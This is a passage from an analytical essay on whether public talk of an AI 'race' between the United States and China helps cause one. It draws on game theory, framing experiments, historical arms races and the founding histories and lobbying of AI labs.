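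An American executive or politician could alarm Beijing by calling for a race, then use Beijing's reaction to influence Washington. But he would have to speak selectively, because a person who says the same thing in every speech reveals nothing about what the government is likely to do. American politicians in both parties have called AI a race for years, so officials in Beijing can learn little from hearing it again. They would learn more if someone who usually avoided the word began to use it.

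The model also doesn't describe companies that warn Congress about Chinese AGI, because the extremist in it never tells his own leader anything new about the rival.

He also fails if a race between two countries is so dangerous that each would rather back down when it expects the other to press on, like drivers heading towards each other. A dovish extremist can then affect the outcome. A peace rally shows the rival that the leader can be made to back down, so the rival becomes bolder and the leader does back down. If two rushed AI projects are far more dangerous than one, public campaigns against racing could likewise embolden the rival and lead the campaigners' own country to back down. The campaigners might accept that if they think one racer is safer than two.

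### Promises that anyone would make

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should be useless even in an assurance game. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness 1998) describes his example, in which two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who has decided not to cooperate still wants the other to, because 8 is better than 7, and so will promise to cooperate just as an honest player would. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

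In the assurance game at the start of this section, a country that plans to race also gains by persuading its rival to hold back, because it gets 3 if the rival holds back and only 2 if it doesn't. If it got 2 either way, like a hunter who catches the same rabbit whatever his companions do, it would gain nothing by lying. Morris and Shin (2000) make the same distinction about an investment game in *Global Games*. If no player who plans not to invest gains by persuading another to invest, players can tell each other the truth and reach the best outcome. Otherwise they won't be completely honest, though their talk may still reveal some information. Baliga and Sjöström's model also relies on partly informative talk.

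Aumann's argument implies that a government will struggle to calm its rival by promising restraint, but it has less force against threats. A government that announces it will race makes its rival more likely to race. That harms the government whatever it plans to do, so the rival has little reason to suspect a bluff. Rivals may therefore believe talk of racing more readily than later reassurance, which would make such talk hard to take back. A rival has more reason to suspect a bluff when a president may be talking to voters or trying to frighten the rival into giving up.

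Charness tested the argument on university students in Barcelona. Strangers played in pairs, and one player in each pair could first mark a slip of paper to tell the other which choice he or she intended to make. In three versions of Aumann's game, senders promised to cooperate 95% of the time. After such a promise, senders and receivers each cooperated 94% of the time. Without messages, players cooperated only 35% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, 80% of senders promised to cooperate, but senders and receivers each refused about 90% of the time.

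Promises were much less effective when the sender had to choose an action before writing the message and everyone knew about this order. Receivers then had reason to suspect that the message was only an attempt to influence them, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. In an earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, both players could send messages before acting, and cooperation rose from 19% to 42%, well short of what Charness found.

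These players risked a few dollars at most, but the order of events matters for AI too. A government that promises restraint after its companies have ordered chips and started building data centres is more like a sender who has already chosen. Its rival has more reason to believe a promise made before the money is spent.

### When the payoffs choose

An assurance game has two stable outcomes. Talk may help decide which one occurs, but *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proves that slight uncertainty about the payoffs can determine the outcome without any talk.

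Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, use Rousseau's hunters to explain the result. With two hunters, each gets 1 if both stay at their posts. A hunter who stays alone gets 0, and one who leaves to chase hares gets an amount that depends on how many hares are in the forest. Each hunter estimates this amount with a small error. If his estimate is above 1, he leaves. If it is just below 1, he knows the other hunter's estimate may well be above 1, so he still leaves. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower estimates.

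A matching argument starts from the opposite case, where hares are so scarce that a hunter would always stay. Together, the two arguments imply that a hunter leaves if he thinks the hares are worth more than half his share of the stag and otherwise stays, however small the errors are.

For two players with the same payoffs, the result is that each chooses as if the other were equally likely to race or hold back. In the assurance game with the threshold of two-thirds, holding back would have an expected payoff of 2 and racing 2.5, so both countries race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If the payoff from mutual racing were only 0.5, the threshold would fall to one-third and both would hold back.

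If governments reason as van Damme and Carlsson's result describes, a speech saying only that the rival is racing should have no effect, because the payoffs already determine what each side expects. Talk about the prize could still have a large effect. If mutual racing is worth 0.5, both countries switch from restraint to racing once their estimate of the value of winning alone rises from 3 to above 3.5. For AI, these payoffs are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and politicians and executives help shape those guesses.

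The result also depends on what the players are unsure about. Both hunters are estimating the number of hares in the same forest, so their estimates are closely linked. Van Damme and Carlsson show that if each hunter instead has a separate 5% chance of coming across an irresistible hare, the two can cooperate as long as leaving is worth no more than 0.95, far above the previous limit of one half. They may also both leave. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty, because the two governments are guessing at the value of the same technology and each has aims its rival can't see.

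The result leaves talk with less influence, but public statements restore some of it. Morris and Shin note that financial markets often seem to overreact when a central banker says something everyone already knew. The reaction makes sense if each trader cares about what the others will do, because traders know that the others have heard a public statement too. Two stable outcomes can return if public information is precise enough compared with what each player knows privately. In Morris and Shin's investment game, players' private estimates might have a typical error of 0.5, on a scale where both outcomes would be possible over a range of 1 if there were no uncertainty. A public forecast with the same typical error leaves only one outcome, but if its error shrinks to 0.2, both can become possible.

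A president's claim about superintelligence is public but imprecise. Like Merton's depositors, officials in Beijing who think the claim is wrong may still have to respond if they believe officials in Washington accept it and will act on it.

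## What experiments and past arms races show

If race talk works by changing what rivals expect of each other, renaming a situation should sometimes change how people act in it, even when the payoffs stay the same. Researchers have tested this by giving the same game different names and comparing how people play it. Past arms races offer a rougher test, because historians can now compare what one side believed about its rival with what the rival was doing.

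### One game under two names

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had people play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They called it the Wall Street Game for half the players and the Community Game for the rest, and changed nothing else. One experiment used students at Stanford University and the other used Israeli military pilots, who played in Hebrew. About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about a third in the Wall Street Game. The gap among the pilots was similar. Cooperation fell in later rounds under both names, as players retaliated against partners who had defected, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

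The researchers had also asked dormitory staff who knew the students, and flying instructors who knew the pilots, to predict how they would play. Their ratings were useless for predicting who would cooperate. When the raters considered both names for the game, they expected the change of name to shift cooperation by only 15 to 20 percentage points, about half the real effect. A politician who says it makes no difference whether people call AI a race may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

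Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews them and puts the Stanford difference at 34.6 points, but only 48 people took part, so a few unusual pairs could have changed the result a lot. In 2012 the economist Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues ran a one-round version with 448 players and found a difference of 18.5 points. An experiment with 204 players in 2020 found 10.7 points. In another, with 52 players, people cooperated 8.9 points less under a community label than under a banker label. The 18.5-point figure is probably the best single guide because it comes from by far the largest of these four experiments.

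Names seem to matter less in larger groups. The 2023 paper also reports an experiment on 188 people in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point contributed therefore returned only 0.4 points to the contributor but 1.6 to the group as a whole. In a single round, the name made no clear difference to contributions. Over ten rounds with changing partners, players contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name, where contributions dropped steeply. So the name can still affect people after they have some experience of each other.

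None of these labels is very close to "race". *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* briefly describes a 1974 experiment that used the label nearest to diplomacy. People cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when told it represented international negotiations than when told it represented economic bargaining.

### What the name changes

A friendly name might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect others to cooperate. Ellingsen and his colleagues designed their experiment to separate these explanations. In one version, only one of the two players controlled her own choice. In another, the players moved in turn. If the word "community" made people want to help, it should have made them more cooperative in these versions too, but the name made no difference in either. It mattered only when two people had to choose at the same time, each guessing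 what the other would do.

This supports the mechanism critics of the race frame have in mind. But in a prisoner's dilemma, expectations shouldn't matter to a player who cares only about money. They mattered in the laboratory because many people like to cooperate when others do and hate to be the only one cooperating. That makes it an assurance game for them, even if the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Governments may not share these preferences, but they don't need to if their payoffs already form an assurance game. In that case, a fall of 18.5 points would take a government's confidence in its rival's restraint from 75% to 56.5%, below the two-thirds it needs.

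The evidence that names work through expectations is fairly consistent, but the direction of the effect varies. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people who moved one after another contributed more when the game was called Wall Street. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for what players expected of each other, so the name again seems to have worked through beliefs, but in the opposite direction. An American speechwriter therefore can't be sure what a word like "race" will lead a Chinese listener to expect. The Zurich experiment also suggests that expectations don't explain the whole effect. Players' concern for other people, measured beforehand, predicted their contributions well under the Community name but poorly under the Wall Street name.

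Some people may not respond to names at all. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013), in *Gender differences in social framing effects*, found that women were highly sensitive to the name and men were not. If this result replicated, it would be a problem for critics of the race frame, because men lead most of the governments and companies that matter for AI. But differences between subgroups in a single experiment often fail to replicate.

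### Crime as a beast

Public debate about AI resembles an argument over policy more than a two-person game, and "race" is one of several metaphors used in it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor can change which policies people favour. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Both versions of the report gave the same crime figures, but one described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. Among students who proposed a solution, 74% of those who read the beast version favoured enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. Only 15 students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, while nearly all the others pointed to the crime figures.

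In a second experiment, which varied a single word, people who read that crime was a "beast" ravaging Addison chose enforcement 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read "virus". Thinking about the word beforehand was not enough to produce this difference. People who supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a report containing neither, gave much the same answers whichever word they had been given. The metaphor's position seemed to matter too. When it opened the report, 40% of beast readers and 22% of virus readers wanted to look further into the police or prisons, but when it came in the last sentence, it had no effect. If that is right, a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what follows, and is most effective at the start of a document like the White House's AI Action Plan, which announces the race in its first line.

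Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated a later version of the study, in which readers chose from a list of five measures instead of writing their own. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* had reported that in this version the metaphor seemed to influence even people who couldn't remember it. Steen and colleagues added a version without a metaphor, which called crime a "problem". They found no detectable effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, one on 253 Dutch people and the others on 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. In the largest, they scored answers from 0 for pure reform to 2 for pure enforcement. Readers averaged 1.05 with the beast metaphor, 1.09 with the virus metaphor and 1.10 with "problem". An experiment of that size had a better than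 80% chance of finding even a small effect.

Reading about crime did change people's minds, whatever the report called it. In the two experiments that measured opinions both before and after the reading, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans. Steen and colleagues' results suggest the subject can matter much more than the metaphor. By the same reasoning, a speech about China catching up in AI might make voters favour speed even if the speaker never used the word "race".

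In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original studies, argued that public opinion about crime had shifted since then, and reported two new experiments in which the metaphors still had an influence. A single word may sometimes nudge people's views on policy, but four careful experiments missed the effect, so it gives little support to a theory of arms races.

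### Experiments about AI itself

No published survey experiment seems to have compared people told that AI is a race with people given the same facts without the word. The closest is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based at Oxford. According to the centre's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more, and each of the others also read one of three short news articles.

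An article quoting a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China barely changed opinions. One quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27%. A third, which gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, had little effect. Even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the survey can't measure the phrase's effect. This may also explain why the official's article had so little effect, since its readers had already heard most of the argument.

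Many respondents did not see arming and cooperating as alternatives. Of those who agreed that the United States should work with China, 29% also wanted more military AI. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation between the two answers of −0.06 among people who read no article and −0.12 among those who read Musk's warning. Both are close to zero, though the second is weak evidence that the warning made people notice a conflict between the two policies.

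Polls show that Americans have accepted much of the race frame without accepting the conclusions politicians draw from it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called it extremely or very important, and that three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Yet *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead might go to China. People can evidently want their country to win and still want it to slow down, though the polls differed in their questions and respondents.

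An experiment published in July 2026 comes closer to how developers behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people online, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front won 100 points, but it could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development. For a company that always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

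Suppose each player in the group with the 60% risk picks one course and keeps to it for nine rounds, the average length of a race. Under the rules, a player's expected points are then roughly as follows.

| Own course | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | 49 | 27 |

This is an assurance game, and a player should stay safe only if the rival is more than about 68% likely to do the same. With the 10% risk, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does. The full game is more complicated because real players could change course from round to round, but the table shows why they had reason to watch each other.

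The best predictor of a player's unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. When the two companies were level and a player had just chosen safely, the odds that the player would choose unsafely next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not another. Players often chose unsafe development even when it carried the 90% risk.

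These patterns are less certain than the paper's title implies. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would make safer choices at 90% than at 60%, and that cautious people would make safer choices than others. Neither prediction held, and they found the other patterns while exploring the data afterwards. A player's choice also depends on everything earlier in the game, so the figures don't prove that one company's move caused the next. Everyone played a race, so the experiment, like GovAI's survey, cannot show what happens when people stop calling AI development one. A setback in the game hurts only the winner, whereas critics of racing worry about a disaster that would hurt everyone.

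### From players to governments

A student who plays one round with a stranger knows almost nothing about the other person, so the name of the game is one of very few clues. The American and Chinese governments have dealt with each other for decades, and they also have spies, satellites and published budgets to learn from. Where they have good evidence about a rival's plans, the word "race" should matter much less. They have little such evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has built, so on that subject their officials may be in a position closer to the students'.

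Both players in the laboratory also hear the game's name from a neutral experimenter, and each knows the other has heard it, which helps them settle on the same expectation. In AI, the word "race" comes from people with an interest in the outcome, and China's foreign ministry publicly rejects it. Beijing may treat an American speech about a race as a strategic move rather than a neutral description. The closest laboratory match is probably a message from the other player, like those in Charness's experiments, which people trusted much less once they had reason to suspect the sender's motives.

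Arms races also involve more people than laboratory games do. A suspicious student can act in seconds, but a president needs advisers, a budget and often a vote in Congress. That delay gives someone the chance to question a mistaken belief, but it also gives officials and contractors time to acquire jobs and factories that depend on that belief. Laboratory games can show that expectations alone can change a choice, but they provide very little evidence about what happens after the money is spent, for which history is a better source.

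### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. By the following summer Germany controlled Czechoslovakia's uranium mines and had stopped selling the ore. Einstein mentioned this in a letter of August 1939 that helped persuade President Roosevelt to support research on atomic weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, was one of many scientists who had fled Hitler and knew how good their former colleagues were. They believed that Germany had a head start and might build an atomic bomb first.

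Fears that Germany had started work on an atomic bomb were correct. But in early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he needed, and was struck by how little he requested. German scientists kept working on a reactor but never achieved a sustained chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, spent its last three years racing a German bomb effort that had more or less stopped. The project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak.

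The Allies learned that Germany was not close to a bomb before they had one themselves. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany was doing any large-scale work. In November the American scientific intelligence mission Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that there was no German bomb and would not be one soon. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer it was wonderful that the Americans wouldn't have to use theirs, and the officer replying that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos once he learned that the Germans had given up, the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The others continued, and by the first test, in July 1945, Germany had been out of the war for two months.

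In 1939 it was reasonable to fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and a government that saw even a small chance of this had a strong case for building its own. The discovery that Germany was not close to having a bomb did not stop the project. By then it had money, momentum and a new use in the war against Japan, and some of those in charge were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

The Manhattan Project partly supports the argument about race talk. It shows that a belief about a rival can set off an enormous effort even when the rival is barely racing. But that belief spread through private letters and secret committees, without any public talk of a race. Nor was it a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because the Germans didn't know about the American project and couldn't respond to it. When British officers secretly recorded captured German physicists in August 1945,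 some of the prisoners at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

The Soviet Union did respond to the American bomb project. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied much more information, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. It would probably have built one eventually in any case. But the Americans, who had feared a race with Germany, ended up in one with the Soviet Union.

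### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach another continent, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Some Americans later compared DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik. American intelligence had few sources inside the Soviet Union, so it relied partly on guesses about what Soviet industry might be able to do. In August 1958 it estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles some time in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Newspapers printed higher figures. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

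Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The first Soviet missile was so large and awkward to fuel that the country put very few into service and waited for a better design. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because American spy planes had not found the missiles, but he wouldn't reveal what the planes had photographed. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number ready for use may have been as low as four. The United States had several dozen missiles and hundreds of long-range bombers.

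So the missile gap was in America's favour. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no sign of a Soviet lead, and the White House quickly played down the remark. The next month the administration asked Congress to speed up production of missile submarines and expand the capacity to build Minuteman, a new land-based missile. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara agreed with White House advisers that 450 missiles would be as effective as the 950 he was requesting, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered".

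McNamara admitted in a 1967 speech that the United States had built more than it needed because in 1961 it could not be sure what the Soviet Union would do. Accurate estimates made it easier to refuse the Air Force the several thousand missiles it wanted. But correcting the belief that the country was behind shrank the programme much less than the belief had expanded it. Kennedy had won the 1960 election by promising to catch up, so he could not easily announce that the country had been ahead all along.

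The missile gap also looks more like a self-fulfilling prophecy than the German bomb does. In October 1961 American officials publicly revealed the true balance, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his missiles, and he faced a growing American force. The following year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians think was partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked. By 1972 the Soviet Union had around 1,500 intercontinental missiles to the United States' 1,054, so the large Soviet force that Americans had feared in 1958 now existed. The American build-up wasn't the only cause, since Soviet generals wanted more missiles anyway and were developing better ones, but it gave them a strong argument for expansion.

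Khrushchev hoped to frighten the Americans into concessions with his boasts, but instead he helped persuade them to build the missiles that exposed his weakness. An American or Chinese government that exaggerates its progress towards superintelligence could make the same mistake.

Photographs eventually settled the question of the missile gap, because missile sites are large and stay in place. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which model is training inside it. A mistaken belief about a rival's AI could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap, which took four years to correct.

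### Restraint that the rival did not return

The third case is the most uncomfortable for critics of racing. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced, without a treaty requiring it, that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers thought that the weapons were unreliable in war, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that biological weapons were dangerous mainly because poorer countries could copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons, opened for signature in 1972, with the Soviet Union among its sponsors. The convention had no system of inspections.

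The Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s, then grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s the leadership approved Biopreparat, a new network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Staff across the wider programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to engineer microbes that would resist antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn the size of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

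One explanation is that the Soviets never believed Nixon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. They were mostly wrong, but in 1975 it emerged that the CIA had kept a few grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of secret American work on biological weapons. How much those reports influenced Soviet leaders remains disputed.

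Another explanation, which does not involve a mistake, is that Soviet leaders wanted new kinds of weapons whatever the Americans did, and saw a treaty without inspections as a chance to get ahead. Around 1972 leading Soviet biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, told the government that genetic engineering would make these weapons possible, an argument that also brought money to a science that had suffered badly under Stalin. The leaders would then have been false doves, like the countries in Baliga and Sjöström's model that promise peace to catch a rival unarmed. Both explanations can be true, since the scientists and soldiers in the programme may have believed in an American threat that their leaders merely found useful.

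The difference matters for anyone who hopes to end a race by announcing restraint. If the Soviets sincerely feared a hidden American programme, visits to American laboratories might have calmed them. If they wanted the weapons regardless, American openness would not have helped, and only inspections inside the Soviet Union could have exposed the cheating. Either way, it was not enough for one side to stop and say so. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote that if the Americans had held back from developing that weapon, Stalin would have taken it for a trick or for weakness.

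But the United States lost very little by its restraint. For two decades it had no biological arsenal while its main enemy secretly built the largest in history, and it did not resume its own programme when it found out. It could tolerate being behind because its nuclear deterrent did not depend on keeping up in germ warfare. In game-theoretic terms, holding back alone was not much worse for it than both sides arming. Aschenbrenner's case for racing assumes that superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. A government that agrees with him could not count on its nuclear weapons to protect it if the other side cheated.

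## What the record shows for the companies, the United States and China

The record on AI runs from 2015 to December 2026. It is less complete than the record of the missile gap because neither the US nor the Chinese government has opened its files. But both have published plans, rules and budgets, and a lawsuit has made public some of the emails in which one company's founders explained their reasons to each other. If race talk helps to create a race, some people should have started or sped up because of what they believed about a rival, whereas changes in what people said should have made little difference to what anyone did if the talk only describes a race that already exists.

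### Someone other than Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". If somebody was going to build it anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading lab working towards AGI, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. In December 2015 they and several others announced OpenAI. The emails came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces them.

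A longer collection, *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, shows how closely the founders watched Google. In November 2015 Musk told the others to announce far more than $100 million in funding, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and they announced $1 billion. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors as a non-profit, about a seventh of the announced sum in total.

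On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and wrote that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". When pay came up again, he told his colleagues to offer more or "get whipped by Deepmind". A company that errs toward overestimating its competitors, as Musk advised, will often move faster than their actual progress requires.

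OpenAI is the clearest case in AI of the expectation of a race producing a new competitor. Altman expected that somebody would build AGI whatever he did, and his own company made that more likely. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google hurried to produce a chatbot in response.

Public race talk had little to do with the founding of OpenAI. The founders were joining a race, but they avoided describing it as one. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and "shift the dialog towards being about humanity winning". The founders also feared what Google would do if it won, however long that took. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one, and by then they feared that Musk might too. People with that worry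 might have wanted a second lab even if they had never thought of AI as a race. Companies were also already competing hard for researchers. By Brockman's account, Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year.

### The lab that held back

Anthropic's founding is a weaker case. Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and started the company early the next year. In *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for Time, Perrigo quotes Amodei as saying that the decision was based on trust and shared values. That explains why they left, but not why they then built models that compete with OpenAI's. Anthropic's reasoning for competing is close to Altman's in 2015. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reports that the company expects powerful AI to arrive whether or not any one firm builds it, and would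 rather have safety-minded developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

Musk followed the same reasoning twice. He helped start OpenAI because he feared Google, and in 2023 he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. Every founder who argues this way can truthfully say that the others would carry on without him, and each new lab makes the argument slightly stronger for the next potential founder.

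Anthropic once tried to avoid setting off a race. In the summer of 2022 it finished training Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and he decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo thinks holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it wasn't totally clear-cut.

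Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's managers had rushed out ChatGPT within weeks after a rumour spread that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, a rumour about a product that Anthropic was holding back helped to start the race Anthropic wanted to avoid. OpenAI's staff had heard that the chatbot existed, but apparently not that Amodei meant to wait. The rumour probably changed only the timing, since OpenAI already had the underlying model and some company would soon have released a good chatbot.

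Anthropic had more success when it announced its restraint. In 2023 it promised not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The promises are voluntary, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, warned that they "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Still, this suggests that labs will sometimes copy a rival's caution when they can see the rival being cautious, as players in an assurance game would.

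### Selling the race in Washington

In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. No such project has come to light. The government did not provide the money, and OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019.

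*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to get what it wants from government. It compares what companies said in testimony, adverts and lobbying papers with the policies they were asking for and the contracts they won. One of the co-authors also wrote Transformer's article, which draws heavily on the paper.

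The companies' requests to government vary widely. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advert to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's advice to the White House that year mentions China more than 30 times and cites the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

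Companies also disagreed about what winning would mean. Nvidia said America wins by sharing its technology with the world, which in practice meant selling chips to China. Amodei told a conference in September 2025 that chips might be the only advantage the United States had, according to Axios (2025). At the same event, Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the race a "business strategy" and proposed judging it by the market share of American chips and models. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) found that business and government leaders agreed on little except that the country must win.

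This kind of evidence shows who used the race frame and what they hoped to gain, but not what officials would have done without it. All the examples are of people who mentioned China, so they can't show whether those people got their way more often than lobbyists who didn't. Transformer also discloses a possible conflict of interest. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy. The article criticises both, so the funding doesn't seem to have spared them criticism.

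### Rules that failed and rules that passed

Invoking the race does not always prevent regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, notes that supporters had warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

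In California, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website claiming that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but he said he objected because it singled out large, expensive models instead of risky uses. The next year he signed a lighter law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The warning about China may have helped weaken support for the first bill, but it didn't stop the state from regulating the same companies.

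David Sacks complained that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". China had been regulating its own companies since 2023. Its rules require developers of public chatbots to register their algorithms and pass security assessments. Much of this is political censorship, which Americans have no reason to copy, but complying with it takes Chinese developers time.

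The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which presented AI development as a race, recommended cutting regulations, discouraging states from writing their own, and approving data centres faster. It also recommended research into how AI models work internally, and federal testing of the most powerful ones for national security risks. Officials who believe in a race can support safety work if they think it will help them win, but they are much less likely to support a rule meant to slow the companies down.

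The executive order that Trump postponed in May 2026 is a good test because he gave his reason in public. That spring, AI's ability to find flaws in software had alarmed banks and officials. Besides the voluntary review of new models, the draft would have had federal agencies use AI to strengthen their own defences. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, citing America's lead over China.

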